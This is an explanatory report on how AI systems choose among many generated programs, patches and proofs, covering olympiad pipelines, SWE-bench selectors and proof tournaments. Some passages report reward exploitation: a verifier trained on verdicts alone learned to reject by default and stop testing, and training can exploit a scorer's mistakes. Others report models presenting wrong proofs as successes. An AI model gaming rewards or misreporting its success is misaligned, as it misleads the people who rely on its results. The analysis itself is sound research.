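The usual way of choosing submissions goes back to AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for Codeforces contests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the system wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten. It first ran every program on the example inputs printed with the problem and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands. A separate model then wrote new test inputs. AlphaCode didn't need the correct outputs for these, which were unknown. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs on every input, then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. With a million programs per problem, the best system solved 34.2% of the problems in a validation set. Without filtering, writing more programs hardly raised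 the solve rate. With filtering and clustering, the rate kept rising but stayed well below what perfect selection would have achieved.

Clustering can raise the chance that fifty submissions include a correct program. Suppose a system writes 10,000 programs that fall into 300 clusters, and the only 20 correct programs make up one cluster. Fifty programs drawn at random include a correct one about 10% of the time. Drawing one program from each of 50 random clusters raises that to 17%, because no two submissions repeat the same mistake. If the clusters are ranked, submitting one program from each of the top 50 succeeds whenever the correct cluster is among them. The selector's task is then much easier than picking the single best program, but it still requires a way to rank the clusters. AlphaCode ranked them by size, on the theory that correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones can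 fail in many ways.

### OpenAI's o1-ioi in 2024

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate pipeline of this kind, which the company built for the 2024 olympiad. The generator was o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. It worked under the contestants' limits of 50 submissions per problem and ten hours in total.

The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs. It wrote other programs, called validators, to check whether an input respects the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It collected 256 inputs per subtask, ran all the candidates on them, and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.

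Each program then received a score from a learned function, minus deductions for errors on the model-written inputs and for failing the public examples. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the weights by replaying the whole submission process on problems from earlier olympiads.

The system submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest and each time choosing the best program from the best cluster. When a program earned full marks on a subtask, the system stopped working on that subtask. Some harder subtasks include all the inputs of an easier one, so once the easier one was solved, the system discarded any candidate for the harder one whose outputs on the easier subtask's test inputs differed from those of the successful program.

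| Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 156 | The generator with 50 tries and no selector |
| 50 chosen by the pipeline | 213 | The whole system under contest rules |
| 10,000, with no selection | 362.14 | Coverage |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. Only the 213 is o1-ioi's score from the contest itself, and it put the system at the 49th percentile. That score comes from a single run on six problems, so a repeat could give a noticeably different one. The 156 is an average over random choices from the same programs, so the 57-point difference is a fair estimate of what the selector added.

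The claim that o1-ioi reached gold rests on its score of 362.14, which it got when OpenAI relaxed the submission limit to 10,000 per problem. With that many submissions, the official tests find the right programs, so a selector has nothing left to do. Codex-S got its 77.5% in the same way, with the benchmark's own unit tests picking the answer. The o1-ioi score shows that the model could write programs good enough for gold somewhere among 10,000 attempts per problem. That would matter to someone who already has a complete set of tests and can run them on every program, but a contestant has neither the tests nor that many submissions.

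The selection gap was therefore 149 points. The pipeline recovered 28% of the 206 points that separated a random choice of 50 submissions from full grading. The gap may have been larger, because *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives the pool as 10,000 programs per subtask in two places and 10,000 per problem in another. If the per-subtask figure is right, 10,000 submissions per problem would have left most of the programs ungraded.

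Much of the benefit of such a pipeline can come from its simplest part, rejecting programs that fail the public tests. On Codeforces, where ratings work much as they do in chess, o1-ioi scored 1807 with no selection and 2214 with the full strategy. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, which is 70% of the total gain.

### o3 and checking inside the attempt

OpenAI later ran o3, the successor to o1, on the same six problems without the clusters, validators or scoring function. For each problem, it sampled 1,024 programs from the full problem statement and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold, within the ordinary limit of 50 submissions.

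One explanation is that o3 was a better generator. It was trained with much more reinforcement learning, and its Codeforces rating was 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with the full pipeline. If correct programs are common enough in the pool, almost any 50 chosen from it will include some.

The other explanation is that o3 did much of the checking before an attempt ended. When a program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program, ran both on small random inputs, and compared the outputs. A mismatch revealed a bug that o3 could then fix. This is a better check than the clustering that o1-ioi's pipeline applied from outside the model, because the slow program's outputs are probably right, whereas clustering only shows which programs agree.

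The two explanations are hard to separate because a check that runs inside an attempt improves each candidate, which makes the generator look stronger in any measurement of the pool. A score for 50 randomly chosen o3 programs would at least show whether the selection rule added anything, but OpenAI reported only the score with the rule. The rule may not have helped much, since a similar one that NVIDIA researchers tried on another model did worse than choosing at random.

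### GenCluster and the tournament

That experiment was part of the work on GenCluster. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on the IOI 2025 problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs per subtask. GenCluster groups the programs much as o1-ioi's pipeline did, using 100 test inputs per subtask, but ranks the clusters by a tournament.

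The program with the longest reasoning represents its cluster in a tournament. It plays ten matches against programs from randomly chosen clusters, and in each match gpt-oss-120b compares the two programs and picks a winner. Models sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so each program appears first in about half of its matches. The system ranks the clusters by wins and submits from the top, cycling through the subtasks from the hardest, as o1-ioi did. Researchers now use similar tournaments to choose among mathematical proofs.

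Samadi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 50 programs per problem from the same pool.

| How the system chose | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277 |
| At random, no clusters | 300 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs most programs share | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, ranked by average mark | 441 |
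| Tournament, ranked by wins | 447 |

AlphaCode's rule of taking the largest clusters first did not improve the score here. Samadi and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods to the difficulty of the problems. When a model rarely writes a correct program, the largest clusters mostly contain programs that make the same mistake. A majority vote on each test output did slightly better, at 314 points. The tournament scored 147 points more than random choice, because comparing two programs can favour a correct one even when correct programs are rare.

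Favoring programs with longer reasoning lowered the score by 23 points compared with a random choice when selecting from the whole pool, but raised it by 40 points when selecting each cluster's entry. Long reasoning may be a sign of confusion among unrelated programs and of care among programs that behave alike, though the experiment did not test this.

The score of 447 would have ranked 26th, less than nine points above the gold threshold of 438.3. It came from one run, as did every other result with 5,000 programs per subtask, so the difference between 441 and 447 means little. The difference between 314 and 447 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the tournament to choose among them took another 7.3 billion.

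### How the gap grows with the pool

Samadi and colleagues also compared the submitted score with the score for unlimited submissions at different pool sizes. With 50 programs per subtask, the submitted score was 332, and the unlimited score was only modestly higher. With 5,000 programs per subtask, the submitted score rose to 447, but the unlimited score rose by more, so the gap widened.

This is hard to avoid because the submission limit stays fixed as the pool of programs grows. The 2025 contest had 39 subtasks. At 50 programs per subtask, the system writes 1,950 programs and can submit 300, or about one in seven. At 5,000 per subtask, it writes 195,000 and can submit one in 650. A larger pool can't reduce coverage, but the selector has to find any new correct programs among a much larger number of wrong ones.

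In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters. But the 50 submissions are shared among all the subtasks of a problem. With six or seven subtasks per problem, each gets seven or eight submissions on average, and more only if the system solves the others early. The system may therefore never submit a program from the cluster ranked 40th.

NVIDIA measured the gap with two models it had trained for programming contests, the small Nemotron-3-Nano-CC and the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) had each model write up to 200 programs per problem and submit ten. Their selector measures how similar the programs are and picks ten that differ as much as possible. It then replaces each of the ten with the most promising of the programs similar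 to it, judged by a simple local rule.

| IOI 2025 score | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem | 291 | 304 |
| Ten chosen from up to 200 | 361 | 344 |
| All 200 | 461 | 505 |

The selection gap is 100 points for the small model and 161 for the large one, Ultra-CC. Ultra-CC is ahead on a single program and further ahead on coverage, but behind when the selector picks ten programs. Anyone who compared only the first ten submissions would think the smaller model was the better programmer.

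### What the official judge's feedback is worth

All the systems above could submit up to 50 times and see the official judge's score after each submission. A system giving one answer to a user doesn't have that help. o1-ioi and GenCluster both used the scores to skip solved subtasks, and o1-ioi also used them to discard programs that contradicted a solved subtask.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested selection without this help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted five of the six problems from IOI 2025, submitting one final program for each and receiving no feedback. A single attempt scored 77 out of 500 on average. When the model wrote 15 programs and chose one itself, it scored 93. Choosing the best of the 15 by their true scores gave 185. The model's own choice therefore recovered only 15% of the points that perfect selection would have added, about half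 the share that o1-ioi's pipeline recovered with 50 graded tries. This comparison is rough because the results varied a lot over the five trials and the generators and contests differ.

The same researchers also spread the 15 programs over three rounds of five. In each round the model chose the best program, and the next round started from that program and one of the rejected ones. The score rose to 172. When human experts made the choices, with the same generator and number of programs, it rose to 222. The 50-point difference measures how much better the experts were at recognising promising programs. The experts' score also exceeded the 185 from perfect selection in a single batch, because a good choice in one round leads to better programs in the next.

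The official judge can replace the expert. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 14-billion-parameter model writes 20 programs for a subtask. The pipeline discards those that fail the sample tests and uses a fixed heuristic to choose one of the rest to submit. The prompt for the next round includes the official verdict and up to five of the latest failed programs. If the model has solved another subtask of the same problem, the prompt also includes that solution. The pipeline scored 343.37 points on IOI 2025, enough for a silver medal.

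Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used a newer model and 40 programs per round. They report 439.28 points with up to 2,000 programs and 507.66 with up to 5,000. The lower score is one point above the gold threshold. They say their pipeline follows the official rules, but it allows up to 50 rounds per subtask, whereas the contest allows 50 submissions per problem. If every round ended in a submission, a problem with seven subtasks could have used 350 submissions. The gold medal would then partly reflect coverage, like o1-ioi's 362 points. The same caution applies to the paper's result on the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team contest that OpenAI's models also attempted. That contest has no cap on submissions, and the model solved ten of the twelve problems, two of them only after more than 100 submissions.

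Ficek and colleagues kept to the cap by running five rounds of ten submissions. Each round started from the best score so far on every subtask and three earlier programs that complemented one another. After five rounds, Nano-CC had 468 points and Ultra-CC had 502, gains of 108 and 158 over the first round. Both scores are close to the coverage of 200 programs generated without feedback, which shows how much the feedback made up for a weak selector. Because it did so mainly by changing the programs generated in later rounds, a five-round score can't be split into coverage and selection as o1-ioi's can.

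The amount of information in the feedback probably matters too. ICPC submissions either pass all the tests or get no credit, and the five rounds added less than one problem out of twelve for either model. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model too little information to improve, though both models had already solved about nine problems in the first round and had few left to solve.

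### The 2026 contest

IOI 2026 took place in Tashkent in August, with nearly 400 contestants. The winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The threshold for a gold medal was 361.12. A version of Ultra-CC that NVIDIA had adapted to the contest scored 535.4. Ficek and colleagues ran it before the problems became public, so the model can't have seen them in training. They also applied the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

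This is a stronger claim than any of the earlier ones, because a complete system with 50 submissions per problem beat the best human by 37 points on unseen problems. The researchers have also described how the system generates, selects and revises programs, and they plan to release the model with code for running it. OpenAI disclosed much less about its IOI 2025 entry, which scored 533.29 and would have placed sixth. It did not publish the selection method or the amount of computation, so outsiders can't tell how much of that score came from the generator. Comparing the two scores doesn't measure progress, because the 2026 problems were harder for people, as the 77-point drop in the gold threshold shows.

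The 2026 problems also tested whether a model could replace the official judge as a source of feedback. Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model that reads a problem and one program, runs its own experiments, and judges whether the program is correct. If it detects a possible fault, it also describes the fault and writes code to generate an input that should trigger it. With gpt-oss-120b as the generator and 50 submissions per problem, the expected score was 334.6 when programs were revised using the official verdicts and 385.46, enough for gold, when they were revised using Arbiter's feedback. The official judge is more accurate, but it returns only a score and each use takes up a submission, whereas Arbiter uses no submissions and describes the possible fault.

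Such a selector is hard to train because few programs are correct. In Arbiter's training data, 85% were wrong. When Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, it learned to favour rejection and almost stopped running tests. Its accuracy on new programs stayed below 60%. They then withheld most of the reward for rejecting a wrong program unless the model produced a valid input on which the program failed. On a separate set of recent contest problems, the trained model's verdicts were correct 87% of the time, up from 71% before training.

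They also tried penalising the model for accepting wrong programs, but left the penalty out of the final Arbiter. On the harder problems in that set, a version trained without the penalty accepted 161 of 210 correct programs (77%) and 46 of 420 wrong ones (11%). With the penalty, the model accepted 63% of correct programs and 7% of wrong ones.

Error rates like these are far too high for choosing a single answer to a hard problem, but they can be good enough for choosing fifty. Suppose one program in 100 is correct, the pool is large, and the selector has the error rates of the version without the penalty. A program picked at random from those it accepts is correct about 7% of the time. Fifty programs picked this way include at least one correct one 97% of the time, compared with 39% for fifty picked at random from the whole pool.

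## Software repair scores reported with a selector

An olympiad contestant can submit fifty programs, but a developer fixing a bug usually wants one patch (a set of edits to the code). The best-known test of bug fixing is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. As Anthropic describes it, the model gets a copy of the project from just before its developers resolved the issue. It reads the issue, edits the code and submits a patch. The grader then runs the unit tests that came with the developers' fix, and the patch counts only if it passes all of them. People call these hidden tests because the model never sees them. "Verified" means that human annotators judged each issue to be clearly described and its tests to be fair to correct solutions.

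A selector may run the project's older tests, which are visible. These tests show whether a patch breaks something that used to work, but not whether it fixes the issue, because a patch that changed nothing would pass every older test that passed before.

### Anthropic's two scores

In 2025, Anthropic published two SWE-bench Verified scores for each of its new Claude Sonnet models.

| Model | Standard setting | Parallel attempts and a selector | Gain |
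|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 points |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* used the 72.7% score in its main text. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic averaged the standard score over ten trials on all 500 issues, giving the model a command line, a file editor and a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens. The prompt told the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. With a longer context window, the model scored 78.2%, but Anthropic kept the lower standard score as its main result because it had linked the longer window to recent faults in its service.

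The higher score has a much shorter description. According to R&D World, Anthropic's system made several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Sonnet 4's 80.2% came from the same kind of procedure. These are selected accuracies because the hidden tests were not used to choose the patches.

To reproduce the 82.0%, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the system made and what it submitted when every patch failed the visible tests. They would also have to copy the "additional complexity" Anthropic mentions in this setting. The biggest obstacle is that Anthropic has not released the scoring model, which has to judge whether a patch fixes the issue. Even with access to the model, they would want to check that its training data excluded the benchmark's issues.

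Readers can tell little about how good the scoring model is from the score alone. The same score could come from 84% coverage with a selector that almost never misses, or from 95% coverage with one that misses on one covered issue in seven.

The measured improvement between models also depends on whether they use a selector. Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 by 4.5 points in the standard setting but by only 1.8 points, or nine issues, when both had a selector. Comparing Sonnet 4's score with a selector to Sonnet 4.5's standard score would make the older model look better.

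Scores from different companies may not cover the same issues. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 issues and Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on 489, because some tests would not run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solves 75% of 477 issues would score between 71.6% and 76.2% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. That range is nearly as wide as the gain from Sonnet 4.5's selector.

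### Selectors that outsiders can inspect

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system and releases its code and all its candidates. Its generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes ten attempts at each issue. In each attempt, it writes a patch and a test script meant to reproduce the bug, then revises both based on the results of running them.

The selector runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most. The model then writes further tests to tell those three apart and picks one based on the results. When the model read all ten patches and chose one, it did worse than choosing by the number of tests passed, but it did better than that method when it chose among the top three. Selection accounted for about 6% of the run's $2,300 cost.

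Ehrlich and colleagues also used the selector on a second pool, which combined their own final patches with those of the top four systems on the public leaderboard in January 2025.

| Pool | Random pick | Selected | Coverage | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten CodeMonkeys attempts | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| One patch from each of five systems | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 27% |

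The last column shows the selector's gain over a random pick divided by the gain a perfect selector would have made. By that measure, the selector did about half as well on the second pool as on the first. Conditional selection accuracy does not show this difference because it is 82% for both pools. A random pick already succeeds on 75% of the covered issues in the second pool, compared with 66% in the first, so the selector contributed less to the second result.

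For a user, the more relevant comparison is with the best of the five systems, which scored 62.8% alone. Running all five and selecting among their patches added 3.4 points.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses a trained selector that its developers call a critic. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, reported that using the critic to choose among five attempts raised the agent's score to 66.4%, from 60.6% with one attempt. The critic is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on records of earlier attempts. The last action in an attempt gets a value of 1 if the finished code passed all its unit tests and 0 if it did not. Each earlier action gets 99% of the value of the action after it, so the first action in a successful attempt of 50 actions is worth 0.61. The critic learns to predict these values, which lets it score a new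 attempt without running any tests.

OpenHands published the critic, so other researchers could test it on a different agent's attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) did so with a model that fixed 55.0% of the issues in one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts, the OpenHands critic reached 59.6% and another published selector reached 59.4%. The paper's own selector, which writes a predicted test report before scoring an attempt, reached 68.2%. The same project trained both that selector and the agent, which may have given the selector an advantage, but an 8.6-point difference between selectors on the same attempts is large.

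Some published selectors did not help a stronger agent. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave several selectors 32 attempts per issue by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which scores 67.0% with one attempt. With four earlier selectors, it scored between 65.0% and 67.6%, and three of the four did worse than a single attempt. With the new selector, SWE-RM, it scored 74.6%.

Part of the explanation may be that many attempts were too long for the earlier selectors. Most of those that scored an agent's record of commands, outputs and edits accepted only about 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues gave their own selector that limit, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and the system solved 67.4% of the issues. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and the system solved 74.4%. The amount of training data also mattered. Selectors trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes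 got worse as the pool of attempts to choose from grew. The researchers attribute this to occasional high scores for unfamiliar kinds of wrong patches.

### Recursive tournament voting

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, dealt with long records by having the model summarise each attempt. Their method, recursive tournament voting, pairs off 16 attempts. For each pair, the model reads the two summaries and votes eight times on which attempt is better. The winners are paired off again in each round, until one is left after four rounds. Comparing summaries worked better than comparing full records, and comparing two attempts at a time worked better than comparing 4, 8 or 16.

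With this selector, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 67.4% to 73.6%. At least one of its 16 attempts was right on 83.4% of issues (the coverage), and the selector picked a right one on 88% of those issues (the conditional selection accuracy). But the 88% includes 158 issues where all 16 attempts were right, so the selector could not fail. On the 259 issues with both right and wrong attempts, it picked a right patch about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a random pick.

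The full method adds a second stage. It stops the first tournament when four attempts remain and gives their summaries to the model, which makes 16 new attempts from a fresh copy of the project. A second tournament then chooses among the new attempts.

| Model | First attempts | Four selected attempts | New attempts | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.6% |
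| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 73.6% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 65.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Each of the first three score columns gives the average over the attempts at that stage. The first and last steps are selection, and the middle one is refinement. For Opus 4.5, selection accounts for 5.6 of the 6.7 points gained and refinement for 1.0. Across the five models, refinement's share of the gain ranges from 14% to 30%.

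Refinement looks more important in another experiment, which used 100 of the issues. Sonnet 4.5's first attempts scored 69.9% on average. When Kim and colleagues gave it four summaries picked at random, its new attempts averaged 75.1%. With four summaries picked by tournament, they averaged 78.1%. Refinement alone therefore produced 5.2 points of the 8.2-point gain in this experiment.

The two accounts differ because selection and refinement both improve results on the same issues, those that the model solves on some attempts but not others. A model that reads four summaries can follow the most convincing one, which is a kind of selection. Whichever step comes first therefore appears to produce most of the gain. On this benchmark, refinement almost never solved an issue that every earlier attempt had failed. Opus 4.5 solved only one such issue in the second stage, after 16 failed attempts.

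Refinement made the model more consistent in both its successes and its failures. The number of issues that Opus 4.5 solved on all 16 attempts rose from 209 to 350, and the number it failed on all 16 rose from 73 to 94. New attempts succeeded 99.2% of the time when all four summaries came from successful attempts, and 0.1% of the time when none did. An error in the first tournament can therefore permanently remove a right answer, and coverage, the share of issues solved at least once, fell from 85.4% to 81.2%.

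The individual comparisons were not very accurate. In matches between a working patch and a failing one, Opus 4.5 picked the working one 67% of the time in the first tournament and 58% in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it 48% of the time in its second tournament, no better than chance, and that tournament added only 0.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, four models picked the working attempt 76–82% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that success is easier to see there because command output often shows it, whereas on SWE-bench the judge has to weigh small differences in code and guess what the hidden tests require.

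The tools, prompt and thinking budget can evidently matter as much as the selector. Kim and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in a minimal agent with only a command line, and it scored 75.6% with 32 attempts and two tournaments. Anthropic reported a higher score, 77.2%, for the average single attempt by the same model. A gain measured on one setup may therefore not carry over to another.

### Can a general agent pick its own best attempt?

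Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic about selection in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They tested agents on coding, web search, reasoning and tool use, with the tools for every kind of task available at once. Extra attempts raised coverage, but they found a persistent "verification gap" between the right answers the models produced and those they could identify.

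The coding tasks were 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Each of five models attempted each task up to four times, then compared its own attempts in pairs to choose one.

| Model | One attempt | Chosen from four | Coverage of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5% | 29.7% | 40.0% |
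| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.8% | 34.9% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.0% | 25.0% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues are right that the models often miss a correct attempt, and there is a gap in every row. But on the coding tasks, every model did better by choosing among its attempts than by making only one. The choices captured 41% to 82% of the possible gain, though with 130 tasks these shares are rough. Results on web search were more mixed, and DeepSeek-R1 captured only 2 of a possible 10 points.

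Two other measures in the paper are harder to interpret. In one, called self-choice, the model judges each attempt separately, but only its verdicts on correct attempts count. A model that approved every attempt would score perfectly, so self-choice is not a selected accuracy.

The other measure uses GPT-5 as an outside judge, and its scores are usually lower than those from the models' own choices. This comparison doesn't show that a model selects among its own attempts better than GPT-5 would, although Li and colleagues suggest that models judge their own work better because it is familiar to them. The score under GPT-5 is lower even when there is only one attempt to choose from. With a single attempt by Qwen3-235B, it is 17.9%, compared with 22.5% for the attempt itself. The lower figure must treat correct attempts as failures when GPT-5 rejected them, a deduction that the models' own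 scores with one attempt don't have.

The researchers also tried making a single attempt longer, which avoids selection. When an agent tried to finish, they told it to keep working until it had used a set number of tokens. On coding tasks, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 14% at 64,000 tokens to 28% at 96,000, then fell to 18% at 128,000. The model failed some tasks that it had solved with fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues avoided such long histories by starting each new attempt from short summaries, but no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same models and tasks.

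### Equal as selectors, unequal as rewards

Shum and colleagues found that a selector's gain doesn't predict how well it will work as a training reward. They compared two early versions of their scoring model. Version A raised the score by 4.7 points when used to choose patches, and version B raised it by 4.5. Using A as the reward in reinforcement learning led to steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

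The researchers explain this with two measures that selection largely doesn't depend on. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which was 0.76 for A and 0.67 for B. The second is calibration, how closely scores match the share of attempts that are right. For example, attempts scored at 0.9 should be right 90% of the time. The average calibration error was 0.08 for A and 0.21 for B.

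A selector works if the attempt it scores highest for each issue is correct. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which attempt is picked, so a badly calibrated selector can still choose well. Training, however, uses the score of every attempt, so an inflated score for a failed attempt teaches the model to repeat the failure.

Hou's faulty checker worked well as a reward because its random errors largely cancelled out. A trained scoring model probably makes the same mistake on similar attempts, which reinforcement learning can exploit. Shum and colleagues did not isolate the cause, because A and B differed in both measures. Their result still shows that one should test a scoring model separately for each use.

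### Patches that pass the hidden tests but are wrong

All the scores above count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked patches from three leading systems that had passed those tests. Of these, 7.8% failed the developers' full test suite, which the benchmark misses because it runs only the test files that the original fix changed. The researchers also generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' own, and about 30% of the passing patches behaved differently. When they inspected such patches by hand, they judged 29% of them to be certainly wrong. They estimated that these weaknesses inflate reported scores by about six percentage points, which is close to the gain from Anthropic's selector.

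A selector could plausibly favour faulty patches that pass the hidden tests. It has no access to those tests, but the OpenHands critic and SWE-RM were both trained on attempts labelled by unit tests. If those unit tests also miss certain faults, some faulty patches will be labelled correct, and the selector will learn to score similar patches highly. The benchmark would then count some of the faulty patches it picks as successes. A selector that writes and runs new tests, as CodeMonkeys does, has some chance of catching a fault that the hidden tests miss.

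To check whether a selector's measured gain is real, researchers can use stronger tests to grade two sets of patches from the same pool, one chosen by the selector and one chosen at random. If the stronger tests reject a larger share of the selector's successes, part of the gain is false. The selector studies described here report their gains on the benchmark's usual tests, so they don't answer this question.

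Tests can also reject correct patches. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from GitHub projects are often too specific, and sometimes have nothing to do with the issue. A test might require the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentions. If a pool contains two correct patches and only one uses that wording, a selector has no good reason to prefer it, but choosing the other looks like a selection error. Part of the selection gap on this benchmark may therefore be due to the tests rather than the selector.

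OpenAI, which produced the Verified set, examined 138 issues that its models often failed. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59% of them had tests that reject working solutions. It stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

### The benchmark at the end of 2026

Anthropic continued to report scores after that, and its Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the issues in 2026, averaged over five trials in the standard setting, with no selector. A perfect selector could add at most 6.1 points to that score, less than the 7.5 that Sonnet 4 gained from an imperfect one. The score is also hard to interpret if OpenAI's audit is right. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 issues have tests that reject some working patches. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 issues, so it must have passed the tests on at least 50 of those 82. It may have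 inferred details that the issues leave out, or it may have seen the original fixes in its training data.

Researchers still publish selector-assisted scores on SWE-bench Verified, as in the 2026 papers by Kim, Shum and their colleagues. The strongest models now solve so many of its tasks in a single attempt that their scores can't distinguish a good selector from a mediocre one. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, leaves more room for a selector to improve the score, since Mythos Preview solved 77.8% of them in the standard setting.

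## Choosing among olympiad proofs

A selector can't run a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose the way it can run code. It usually can't hold a vote on final answers either, because the problem already states what to prove. Even when a problem asks for a number, a vote on the number doesn't show which proofs are valid, since a wrong argument can end in the right answer. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people checked the full reasoning on contest problems with numerical answers, instead of only the final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

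Wrong proofs can also read well. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect proofs. The models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of them, 109 of which came from o3, and claimed success in the rest. One proof reversed an inequality sign in the middle of an otherwise orderly calculation. Another checked a claim about triangles in the equilateral case and a few numerical examples, then asserted it for all acute triangles. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from 2004 in more than 15 proofs, often ones unrelated to geometry, when it seemed to be stuck.

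A proof assistant would catch all of these errors, but in 2025 requiring formal proofs meant losing most of the correct solutions. The best formal-proof model that Dekoninck and colleagues compared solved less than 19% of a set of problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. Gemini's prose proofs were correct for almost 83% of a sample from the same set.

### The Open Proof Corpus experiment

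The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. The thirteen people who graded them were all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their country's selection for it. They marked a proof right if it would earn at least five of the seven points at an olympiad, and wrong otherwise. Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, which implies that each grader errs about 5% of the time.

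In the selection experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 152 hard problems. The same model then used four different methods to choose one proof per problem.

| Method | How o4-mini chose | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Judged each proof right or wrong and took any that it called right | 8 |
| Score | Gave each proof 0 to 7 points and took the highest | 8 |
| Knockout | Compared proofs in pairs, with only the winners advancing | 7 |
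| Full tournament | Compared every proof with every other and took the highest-rated | 28 |

Elsewhere in the project, human graders saw a list of possible errors that o4-mini wrote. Dekoninck and colleagues removed the list for this part so that the model selecting the proofs could not also influence the graders.

A single proof was right 26% of the time. Standard selection, by verdict or score, raised this to 36%, and the best tournament raised it to 47%. These figures appear to come from the 60 problems on which people graded all eight proofs. On that set, the two tournaments beat selection by verdict or score by about 10 points, and the full tournament beat the knockout by 3 points. Verdicts and scores stopped improving after about five proofs, while both tournaments were still improving at eight.

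On the remaining problems, people graded only the proofs that a selector had chosen. Grading is slow. In a similar test, *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed about 90 hours of work to grade 864 proofs of 18 problems. Dekoninck and colleagues dropped 18 problems on which a bug had made the full tournament choose wrongly, which left 134. On these, the full tournament raised accuracy by 17 points, compared with 21 in the headline result. They did not run the knockout on this larger set. The larger set is not an independent check, because it includes at least 42 of the original 60 problems.

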